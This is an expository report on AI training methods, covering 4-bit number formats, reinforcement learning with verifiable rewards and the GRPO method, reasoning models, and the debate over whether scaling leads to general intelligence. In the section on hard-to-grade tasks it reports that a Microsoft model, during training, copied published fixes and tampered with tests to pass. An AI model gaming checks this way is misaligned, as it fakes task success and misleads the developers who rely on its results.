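*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, October 2026) compared the available techniques on equal terms and combined the best of them. One of these, Four Over Six, chooses for each block whether its largest number should become 6 or 4. This helps because the gap between 4 and 6 is wide. In a block whose largest number is 1.2, a value of 1.0 comes back as 0.8 or 1.2 if the scale is 0.2 (which maps 1.2 to 6), but as 0.9 if the scale is 0.3 (which maps 1.2 to 4). Another replaces stochastic rounding with random mixing and a corrected scale, which also avoids bias but adds less noise.

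After a trillion tokens, the combined recipe trailed BF16 by just under 1.2% in a model with 8 billion parameters and by 0.81% in a mixture of experts with 30 billion. These gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller than with Nvidia's 2025 recipe. Better rounding has not removed the need for some 16-bit layers, since the smaller model still diverged after 300 billion tokens when every layer used 4 bits.

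MXFP4 can also do better than Nvidia's comparison suggested. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the chipmaker AMD, describes a way to reduce a fault called oscillation. When a weight moves from 0.249 to 0.251, its rounded value jumps from 0 to 0.5, and it may jump back at the next step. The method finds weights whose rounded values have moved more than four times as far as the weights themselves over 200 steps, and sets each weight to the nearest allowed value, away from the rounding boundary. This cut the extra training steps needed to reach a target loss from 20% to 5%. The test used a 20-billion-parameter model but only about 2 billion tokens, and it simulated MXFP4 on older chips, so it did not measure the format's real speed.

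Researchers do not yet agree on which techniques are essential. *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (2026) reports that, with all three multiplications in MXFP4, an 8-billion-parameter model failed to converge when either stochastic rounding or a randomised Hadamard transform was used alone. It converged with a fixed transform, but needed 8–9% more tokens. AMD's recipe, which includes both stochastic rounding and a randomised Hadamard transform, also converged. Short trials may explain some of the disagreement, since Agrusa's team found that the ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens.

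Even a 1% gap in loss can take a lot of compute to close, because loss falls so slowly as compute increases. For a model of Chinchilla's size and training data, the scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues implies that making up 0.4% takes about 1.3 times the compute, and making up 0.8% takes about 1.7 times. Blackwell chips multiply two to three times as fast in 4 bits as in 8, but only part of a training run benefits. 4-bit training therefore keeps an advantage over 8-bit training at the gap Nvidia measured in Ultra, but that advantage could nearly disappear if the gap were twice as large.

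### How many bits are best?

Kumar and colleagues also asked which precision gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. They treated rounding as a loss of parameters. If weights, activations and attention all have P bits, a model with N parameters performs like one with

effective N = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

where γ is a fitted constant. They assumed that the cost of training is proportional to N × D × P. The best precision is then the one with the most effective parameters per unit of cost, and it doesn't depend on the size of the budget. Their fit put it at 7 to 8 bits. Setting γ to 4, a round value that gives an optimum of 7.6 bits, illustrates the trade-off:

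| Bits | Effective share of the parameters | Effective parameters per unit of cost (16 bits = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1.00 |
| 8 | 65% | 1.37 |
| 4 | 25% | 1.07 |
| 2 | 6% | 0.52 |

On this account, 16 bits are wasteful, and going below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large to reach the same loss. But the fit used models with at most 220 million parameters, in integer formats and without the newer remedies for outliers. The team called its results "suggestive rather than prescriptive".

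Later work has cast doubt on the specific number. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the formula was badly wrong for floating-point formats at low precision, and that the best precision rises with compute. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) offers a possible reason. It proves that, in a much simpler model, rounding errors proportional to a number's size, as in floating point, leave the effective number of parameters unchanged, while errors of a fixed size, as with integers, reduce it. *QuEST* (2025) kept the idea of effective parameters but used a better training method, and the best precision moved to about 4 bits. The best precision therefore depends partly on the training method, and it has fallen as methods improved.

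### Below 4 bits

QuEST also trained models stably with 1-bit weights and activations, though they were less efficient than the 4-bit ones. Microsoft's BitNet models restrict weights to −1, 0 or 1, which requires log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits each, and keep activations at 8 bits. Multiplying by such a weight means adding the input, subtracting it or skipping it. Microsoft reported in 2025 that a version with 2 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens, performed about as well as ordinary models of its size. This shows that very low precision can work in a small model, but not that it is the best use of a large budget.

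Developers have so far halved the number of bits twice, from 16 to 8 and then to 4. Eight bits is well established for both training and running models. Four bits is established for the weights of released models, and Nvidia has shown that it works for most of the arithmetic in a very large training run, with some layers kept at higher precision.

The evidence for a third halving, from 4 bits to 2, is weak. QuEST found 4 bits slightly better than 3, and even the fastest format on Nvidia's Rubin chips has 4 bits, so 2-bit numbers would save memory on those chips but not speed up arithmetic. The scales also take up a larger share of memory as the numbers shrink. With an 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers, 2-bit weights take 2.5 bits each and NVFP4's take 4.5, a ratio of 1.8 rather than 2. A 2-bit model would save memory only if it could match a 4-bit one with less than 1.8 times as many parameters.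 In the illustration above, it would need about four times as many.

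## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The inventions described so far make prediction more efficient or more accurate. But training a model only to predict text does not directly reward correct answers. Given a hard equation, the model continues the text as the people who wrote its training data might have, and many of them made mistakes. Reinforcement learning changes the objective from predicting likely text to producing attempts that score well.

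The older form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a second network learns to predict which one they will prefer. The language model is then trained to score well with that network. This makes the model more helpful, but it also rewards answers that only look right.

Mathematics and programming allow a stricter test, because a program can compare the final answer with a known one or run the code. Researchers call training with rewards from such tests reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the stricter test as one reason why RLVR became central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026.

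### One training step

DeepSeek introduced a simple and widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in 2024. Suppose the problem is 17 × 24. One step goes as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem. It picks tokens at random according to its probabilities, so the answers differ. Say that four of them end in 408, 398, 418 and 308.
2. A program gives 1 to a right answer and 0 to a wrong one, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0.
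3. The program compares each score with the group's average.
4. Gradient descent makes every token in the better answers more likely and every token in the worse ones less likely.

The comparison in step 3 is called the advantage:

advantage of answer i = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Here the mean score is 0.25, and the scores differ from it by 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. The squares of these differences average 0.1875, and the square root of that average is the standard deviation, 0.433. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does, gives the right answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. Some programs divide the sum of the squares by three instead of four, which gives advantages of 1.5 and −0.5.

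Earlier methods needed another network to estimate how well the model would do. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. It also limits how far one batch can move the model. With a typical limit of 20%, a token in a correct answer whose probability has already risen from 0.10 to 0.12 gets no further push from that batch.

If all four answers are wrong, or all four are right, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Otherwise, if a share p of the answers is right, each right answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), which is 1 when half are right and about 11 when only one in 128 is. As the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, this gives extra weight to problems that are nearly always or nearly never solved. Microsoft AI filters out such problems. It samples 16 answers to each problem, goes on to 128 only if between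 5% and 80% are right, and trains only on problems where the final share is between 10% and 80%.

Reinforcement learning provides a much sparser training signal than pretraining. In pretraining every token has a target, whereas 128 answers of up to 128,000 tokens each produce only 128 scores. Every token in an answer shares the same advantage, including those in mistakes the model later corrected. This misassigned credit averages out only over many samples. The method also needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, so it comes after pretraining.

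### Why writing out the steps helps

Nothing in this reward asks for reasoning. Answers that work through the problem are right more often, so training favours them.

Models that write out their working are right more often because a transformer does a fixed amount of work per token. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example performs 140 billion operations per token, in 80 layers. If it has to give the answer to 17 × 24 at once, the whole multiplication must fit into those 80 layers. If it first writes "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68", each part is easy, and attention can retrieve the 340 for the addition. A thousand tokens of working allow 140 trillion operations. More importantly, they allow a chain of up to 80,000 layers in which later steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

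Accuracy rises slowly with the number of tokens. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was the first prominent model of this type. On that year's AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, and using a trained scorer to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. Each further gain of about ten points took many times more computation, which is typical, although the selection rule also changed.

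The savings in attention and number formats matter most when a model reasons at length. The example model at 16 bits on a B200 needs at least 17.5 milliseconds per token, so 100,000 tokens of reasoning take at least 29 minutes. At 4.5 bits per parameter, the minimum falls to 8 minutes, not counting the time to read the cache. A reasoning model using the hardware and attention of 2017 would have been close to useless.

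### From DeepSeek-R1 to MAI-Thinking-1

OpenAI kept o1's training method secret. In January 2025, DeepSeek published the method for its own reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The first version, R1-Zero, started from the pretrained DeepSeek-V3 and used only rule-based rewards for correct answers and the right format. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to over 70%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

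For the finished R1, DeepSeek therefore started training with a few thousand readable examples, then used reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. Next, it trained the model on about 800,000 selected answers and other texts. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), learned preference rewards were used only in the last stage, once the model could reason well. Newer models have long since overtaken both o1 and R1.

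Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 in a much longer run. The model had never seen reasoning traces from another AI, and its scores kept climbing over thousands of steps. The report describes the gains as log-linear, meaning each doubling of the number of steps adds about the same amount. Microsoft AI repeatedly doubled the limit on answer length, from 8,000 tokens to 128,000. A length penalty applied mainly to problems the model usually solved, so it learned to be brief on easy ones. The finished model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME.

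The smooth curve includes some restarts. When small numerical errors made a run collapse, Microsoft AI collected about a million of the model's own successful solutions, trained a fresh copy on them and carried on from there. The team did the same to move to newer pretrained models, so part of the climb may come from better pretraining. The report still shows that reinforcement learning can run for a long time without its gains levelling off, though on a log-linear curve each further step up takes twice as much training as the one before.

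### The same loss, a higher score

OpenAI's published losses allow comparisons between models whose pretraining was about equally good. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, makes such a comparison in a post of 4 December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The figures below are from his post, as reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The scores are on Anthropic's own version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into a single scale (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*).

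| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the same scores for GPT-4o and o3 and attributes much of the gap between them to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, which had better pretraining but was not a reasoning model, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, while o3 scored 22 points higher. Anthropic's models show a smaller effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

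This comparison is not controlled. OpenAI doesn't say which pretrained model each product is built on, and AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* guesses that o1 came from GPT-4o but the released o3 from GPT-4.1. Developers also fine-tune reasoning models on selected solutions, and o3 writes far more tokens per answer than GPT-4o. The 22-point gain therefore measures the combined effect of later training and longer answers. Even so, a gain that large with almost no change in loss is hard to reconcile with the idea that prediction is all that matters. On the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and reasoning, though pretraining has since picked up again.

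### New abilities or latent ones?

A higher score could mean that the model has learned something new, or that it now does reliably what it could already do occasionally. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. A pretrained model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

Yue and colleagues applied this test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the pretrained models caught up when given many. The pretrained models could already produce the reasoning in the trained models' answers, and the range of solvable problems often shrank as training went on. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, did add new reasoning patterns. A later study, *When RLVR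 Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), identifies the problems at risk as those that the pretrained model solves only rarely. Training on a limited number of samples can eliminate those rare successes.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on 120 AIME problems, before and after reinforcement learning. The pretrained version solved 10.0% at the first attempt and the RL-trained version 19.3%. They then let the pretrained model write, but substituted the RL-trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced only 4% of the tokens and raised the score to 18.4%. Just forcing the pretrained model to begin with "Alright", the RL-trained model's usual opening, raised it to 13.2%.

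This result supports latent ability less strongly than it first appears to. The pretrained model wrote 96% of the text, but the borrowed tokens had more influence than their 4% share suggests, because each one changes everything written after it, and the answers became nearly twice as long. Favouring whole answers to which the pretrained model assigned high probability did not produce the same gain on these problems. So training did more than make likely answers likelier, and at certain points the trained model made choices that the pretrained model would not have made.

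There is also evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new abilities. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) tested a model that reads images on mazes. Before training, the model almost never solved mazes longer than two steps, and it failed those of five or more steps even with 512 attempts. After training, it could solve mazes of up to about six steps. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some mathematics problems the pretrained model couldn't solve became solvable during training. Training only on problems that the model had failed eight times out of eight raised pass@256 above the pretrained model's, while training on easier ones could lower it. However, eight failures are only weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, because a model that solves it 5% of the time would still fail all eight attempts about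 two times in three.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes one way to reconcile the conflicting results, which is that early training narrows what a model can do and prolonged training widens it. That would explain why short experiments tend to find only sharpening.

The two sides may also be closer than they sound, because reliability at small steps becomes ability at long tasks. A model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time finishes about once in a million attempts. At 95% per step, it finishes 36% of the time. The first model could already do each step some of the time, but nobody would say it could do the task. Whether a system reliably finishes the task seems the better standard for judging whether it can do skilled work, particularly where no one can pick the right answer out of 256.

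### A new combination of old parts

All of the parts already existed. Algorithms that make successful actions more probable date from the early 1990s, and the limit on the size of each update comes from a 2017 method. Researchers showed in 2022 that asking a model to write out its steps improves its answers. With GRPO, DeepSeek mainly contributed a simplification. Pachocki's view that later techniques mostly harness what pretraining has produced fits both this history and the finding about the 4% of tokens.

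Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning could be called a jump because they greatly change what a language model is. The model now learns from results as well as from human text, and its developers can make it more accurate after training by letting it write more. These changes still count as an upgrade under the rule set out at the start, since gradient descent trains the same kind of network on scored attempts. This is probably the best example so far of rearranging a few familiar ingredients to achieve what more pretraining at that time had not.

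### Tasks that are hard to grade

All of this depends on a grader. *SARL* (2026) calls the need for checkable answers a bottleneck wherever the truth is ambiguous, and it limited Microsoft's training data even in mathematics. A third of the problems in Microsoft's science and mathematics set were originally proofs. The team rewrote them as questions with a definite answer, because grading proofs directly would have needed a stronger AI judge, and dropped those it couldn't convert. For programming, it began with 4.87 million real code changes linked to reported issues, but only 5.5% of them became usable exercises.

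A model can cheat even when its task is checkable. During training, Microsoft's model looked up the published fix online, searched the project's stored history for it, and tampered with the tests. The team blocked each method they discovered, but some ways of tampering remain difficult to prevent. A correct result is also weak evidence of sound reasoning, and *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues that the written steps may not have produced the answer.

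Developers have two ways to extend reinforcement learning beyond tasks with exact checks. They can use AI judges or learned preferences where no exact check exists, as Microsoft does for helpfulness, or combine them with exact checks, as *G3PO* (2026) proposes. This brings back the old problem of rewarding what looks good to the judge. They can also train on tasks with exact checks and hope that the skills carry over. Microsoft found that training on science and mathematics problems also improved software engineering and tool use, but the reverse was not true. Some skills therefore do transfer, but software engineering and tool use have their own graders, so the result is weak evidence about transfer to management or law.

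GRPO is also hard to apply to long real-world tasks, because it compares many attempts at the same problem from the same starting point. A company can't conduct the same negotiation 128 times, and it may wait a year to learn whether one strategy worked. Training for such tasks needs either a simulation good enough to practise in or a way of learning from far fewer attempts.

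## The view that present methods are enough, with scale or a few more advances

Most people who think present methods will lead to general intelligence accept that today's models have gaps, including difficulty with tasks that nobody can grade. They expect the gaps to close as training grows, or after a few more inventions like those described so far.

### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument for scale is "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton wrote that over 70 years of AI research, researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge of a problem into programs, which helped for a while, until general methods with much more computing power did better. Chess programs built around grandmasters' concepts lost to programs that searched through more positions. Much the same happened in Go, speech recognition and image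 recognition. Sutton argued that two general methods, search and learning, keep improving as computation gets cheaper.

Genewein and colleagues explain the reasoning behind this view. Learning is a search through possible models of the world, and planning is a search through possible futures. If intelligence is largely search, more compute produces more intelligence. But they add that brute force fails on almost every realistic problem, even chess. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the work by 35, and a thousand times the compute lets a program look less than two moves further. Chess programs became so strong because they also got better at deciding which moves to ignore.

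The Bitter Lesson therefore gives a good reason to prefer general methods to hand-written rules. It doesn't show that today's general methods are the right ones, and Sutton has since become a critic of language models.

### Amodei's seven factors

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set out a similar view two years before Sutton's essay, in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He described it in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. As Amodei remembers it, he argued that clever new methods matter much less than seven things: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at any scale, and two that concern the stability of the numbers inside the network. Objectives that scale this way include predicting tokens and,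 in reinforcement learning, reaching a goal.

Amodei's main evidence is that language models generalised better when their training data became broader. GPT-1 was trained on fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 was trained on pages from across the web, and it began to complete patterns it had never seen. Given a list of houses with their floor areas and prices, it continued the list sensibly, which amounts to a rough linear regression. He thinks reinforcement learning is now going through the same change, as developers move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. If he is right, developers won't have to train a model on every office skill, because it will learn the rest from a broad enough set of tasks.

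Patel pointed out that models need vastly more text than a person ever reads, which suggests that they lack something people have. Amodei called this a genuine puzzle but guessed that it doesn't matter. A network starts from random weights, whereas evolution has given the brain much of its structure, so pretraining has to supply some of what evolution gave us. Once trained, a model learns quickly from whatever is in its context, and a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. Amodei thinks that broad training and learning in context "may just be enough".

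Patel's counterexample was his own video editor, who spends months learning what the audience likes. Amodei replied that a coding agent reads the codebase and learns in minutes what takes a new engineer months. Patel answered that this works because programmers leave a written record of nearly everything, which people in few other jobs do. Amodei expects models to make up for the missing record by reading old edits and asking questions. He also expects them to hold more in longer contexts, and he considers lengthening the context an engineering problem, not a research problem.

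The memory arithmetic supports him. At DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate of roughly 5 GB per million tokens, 100 million tokens would take up about 500 GB, which two of Nvidia's Rubin chips could hold. A model may still not use that much text well, since V4-Pro's accuracy already declines beyond about 128,000 tokens.

Amodei gave a 90% chance that within ten years there would be "a country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for large numbers of AI systems at the level of Nobel laureates. The remaining 10% allowed for wars and other disruptions, and for uncertainty about tasks that are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He was almost sure that skills learned on other tasks would carry over to these, and told Patel that Anthropic was already seeing this happen.

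### From prediction to understanding

Amodei's case rests mostly on trends. If OpenAI's Pachocki is right that other techniques mostly harness the results of compression, there is a reason to expect the trends to continue. The argument from compression to understanding has five steps:

1. Predicting text and compressing it are the same task.
2. To compress text it has never seen, a model must find the rules that produced the text.
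3. Those rules include facts about the world and the ways people reason.
4. Training by gradient descent finds such rules.
5. A model that has found them can use them for other purposes, which is what understanding means in practice.

The first step is that better predictions are mathematically equivalent to shorter files. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, adds that the equivalence holds almost exactly in practice, because arithmetic coding compresses a long text to within a couple of bits of the theoretical minimum.

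The second step is nearly as solid. Suppose a text contains all 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers. The answers lie between 200 and 1,998, so a program that can't add needs about 11 bits to store each one, or 1.1 MB in total. A program that can add predicts every answer with near certainty, so the answers take up almost no space, and the rule for addition fits into a few hundred bytes.

Weights & Biases, a company that makes machine-learning tools, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team reasoned this way and linked their reasoning to Solomonoff induction. This is an ideal method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter ones more weight. No computer can carry it out, so its theoretical guarantees don't extend to a network trained by gradient descent.

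The third step holds for whatever people write down. A bug report followed by its fix contains a lot of reasoning about programs, and a model that follows that reasoning will predict the fix better. Text records much less of a video editor's sense of timing, however.

Evidence on the fourth step is mixed. An article on the news site Transformer, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, describes two experiments. In one, researchers trained a small GPT on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. The network's internal activity represented the board, and the network used that representation to choose moves. In the other, transformers learned to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but the map implied by their internal activity was full of impossible routes. A model can therefore predict very well,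 at least on familiar routes, without having found the true rules.

The fifth step has a gap that matters for forecasting. The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict. If one token in 10,000 depends on a difficult piece of reasoning, a model that raises its probability for those tokens from 1% to 50% lowers its average loss by only 0.0004. The whole drop in loss from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about 0.08, according to figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). An important ability could appear with hardly any change in the loss, or only at a loss far below any yet reached. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, made a related objection to Pachocki that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase).

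Anthropic's Kaplan accepts part of the argument. He calls loss an excellent research tool because it forecasts how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he agrees with Mowshowitz that it leaves out later training. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), he also points out that developers can change the loss figure by choosing a different training mix or test format. He expects that if companies agreed to limit loss alone, they would put their compute into reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes him as saying this "may be a more dangerous path". Kaplan, who co-discovered the scaling laws, therefore thinks that at least two kinds of training scale and that compression accounts for one of them.

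A rough measurement also suggests that capability doesn't come only from compression, because models with equally good pretraining still become more capable from one year to the next. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (November 2026) that open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss improve 52% as fast as the best open-weight models do, with a range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov isn't sure that this holds for the leading closed models. If it does, better compression explains perhaps half of recent progress, which is a substantial share but too small to support the claim of "mostly harnessing".

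The compression argument also doesn't establish how to build a better compressor, which could be a larger network or a new design. Pachocki himself thinks many advances in pretraining could come in quick succession as soon as 2027, so he isn't relying on size alone.

### A few more advances

DeepMind's Genewein and colleagues go further and report a "relatively broad consensus" that the current recipe will not reach human-level AGI. That recipe consists of pretraining, fine-tuning that includes reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, and access to tools and stored documents, all with frozen parameters. They think it lacks a nearly unlimited context or a better working memory, the ability to keep learning during use, and more reliable decisions in interactive settings.

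DeepMind's team calls such changes evolutions of the current paradigm, because many researchers are already pursuing them with frontier-scale models. A paradigm shift would be a completely new architecture or optimisation procedure, which the team expects mainly if the evolutions stop working. The team would call pretraining a network by reinforcement learning a paradigm shift, but under the rule used here it counts as an upgrade, because gradient descent would still train the network on scored attempts.

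Most of their study concerns what could follow AGI. They describe four routes to superintelligence, which they define informally as a system more capable than large human organisations. The routes are further scaling, paradigm shifts, large groups of cooperating AI agents, and AI that improves AI. For scaling, they multiply three yearly trends: 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, 2.5 times as much spending, and algorithms that need a third of the compute for the same result. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10.

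In the scaling law fitted by Besiroglu's team, halving both penalties takes about 49 times the compute. A developer whose training runs grew tenfold each year would reach that in under two years. Without the familiar kind of improvement, hardware and spending alone would take about three. Each of the three trends is uncertain, though, and spending can't grow 2.5-fold every year for very long.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, bets that AGI will need both scaling and innovation. In a remark quoted in *AGI, ASI, A*I*, a collection of researchers' opinions, he says that half of DeepMind's effort goes into each. In an interview cited by Transformer, he gave a roughly 50% chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing. The first figure describes how DeepMind divides its effort and the second is a probability, so neither is an estimate of how much of the way to AGI scaling will take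 us.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has bet that researchers will find another architecture as much better than the transformer as the transformer was than the LSTM, perhaps with AI's help. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, reported this in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*. Marcus reads this as a retreat, because Altman had claimed 14 months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. But in the quoted remarks, Altman says only that a better design probably exists, not that AGI requires one. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new architectures.

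Altman and Marcus may also disagree less about the technology than about what to call it. The transformer replaced recurrence with attention but kept gradient descent and next-token prediction. If Altman's new architecture also kept them, it would count as an upgrade in this report, however large the gain. Marcus could still call it proof that scaling had failed, and that would be a fair objection to the claim that scale alone is enough.

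John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, is more agnostic. He says in *AGI, ASI, A*I* that "it's hard to know what we need." In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), three researchers had to name the most likely technical reason why the world might still lack superintelligence in 2036. Schulman described a cycle in which a new model amazes people, some call it AGI, and after a month or so it starts to feel dumb. Poor judgment and weak self-checking hold it back, the next model fixes some of this, and the cycle begins again. He didn't claim to know how many more rounds there would be. Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten said that, for him, the answer depends on how far the transformer with reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip, but nobody has a way to measure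 that distance.

### Why Patel changed his mind

Patel spent much of 2025 and 2026 arguing that models that can't learn on the job would have a limited effect on the economy. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

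AI's progress in mathematics did the most to persuade Patel. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, but in 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This autumn one of them solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence that AI can ask deep new questions. But Patel thinks this limitation matters less for AI research, where a laboratory mainly wants to know whether a new training recipe works and can find out by trying it.

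In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still describes GPT-6 as a narrow intelligence: "It can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor." He hasn't withdrawn his claim that something is missing, but he now expects AI to find it soon. His new position is therefore a form of the view that present methods need a few more advances, and it depends on whether AI systems can do the research those advances require.

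### Does the thesis exclude anything?

The meaning of "scaling" has changed several times. In 2020 it mostly meant more parameters, and after Chinchilla it meant more data as well. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the years up to GPT-4 as "more-or-less the same thing at ever-larger scales", with the amount of pretraining growing a millionfold from GPT-1. OpenAI tried scaling up by another factor of ten with GPT-4.5, but soon retired the model. By then developers were scaling reinforcement learning and the length of the model's reasoning instead. If "scaling" is redefined to include every new method that works, the claim that scaling works can't be proven wrong.

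Amodei would answer that his list hasn't changed. Reinforcement learning was on it in 2017, under objectives that scale. The list also excluded several things that researchers were then trying, such as treating reasoning as a problem separate from language. These choices could have proved wrong, but so far they have turned out well. However, Amodei was recalling the list more than eight years later, and it doesn't include letting a model reason for longer when it answers. Items such as "quality of data" and "an objective that scales" are also broad enough to cover a great deal of invention. Researchers still had to find out which rewards make a language model reason well, and the answer sped up progress. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

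Sceptics also tend to change their standards. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people shrug off each thing AI achieves and name another that would really impress them. This is a fair criticism of some sceptics, but it doesn't make the scaling thesis easier to test. Supporters of the thesis still have to say in advance what would change their minds.

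The narrowest version of this view, that more pretraining alone is enough, has already done badly, as the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 showed. A wider version that includes more reinforcement learning and longer contexts is harder to refute, but Amodei has given a timescale for it. In February 2026 he guessed that within one to three years an AI would be as good as a human editor with six months in the job. If by early 2029 contexts are a hundred times longer and training covers far more tasks, but models still don't get better at a job the way that editor does, scaling up present methods will have failed to do what its best-known defender said it would. It would also count against his view if scores kept rising on tasks a program can grade and stayed flat on the rest.

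Pachocki also predicts further transformative capabilities once the loss on OpenAI's test falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news. The model that began producing major mathematical results had a loss of about 0.76. If models reach the lower range and do nothing important that their predecessors couldn't, the compression argument will look much weaker. His prediction would be a fairer test of the argument if he named the capabilities beforehand, because almost any new model does something its makers can call transformative.

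The claim that a few more advances of a familiar kind will be enough is the hardest to refute, because if one advance fails, there are others to try. The clearest evidence against it would be a system that learned by something other than gradient descent, or reasoned outside any neural network, and did skilled work that the present line of models couldn't do at similar cost.

Without such a rival, the evidence would build up slowly. Amodei saw a good chance of solving continual learning, in which a single model keeps learning on the job, within a year or two. If several years of well-funded work gave models longer memories but left them just as slow to master anything unfamiliar, that would be a strong sign that the missing piece is of another kind. Patel proposes measures that don't depend on any particular method. One is how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, since people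 still learn new games much faster. Another is whether an AI trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. It would be astonishing if an AI passed that test, but nearly every skilled person would fail it, so an AI's failure would prove little.

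## The view that a different kind of learning system is needed

Several well-known researchers have concluded that general intelligence needs a different kind of learning system, but they disagree about what is missing. Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton object to what language models learn from. François Chollet and Gary Marcus think neural networks store knowledge in the wrong form for reasoning about anything new. Ilya Sutskever and Steven Byrnes think the problem is how networks learn, which they consider much worse than how the brain learns.

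### LeCun on predicting a messy world

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build an alternative to language models. In *World Models*, the slides of a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) accepts that predicting the next piece of a sequence works very well for text, but argues that it fails for continuous, noisy data such as video and sensor readings.

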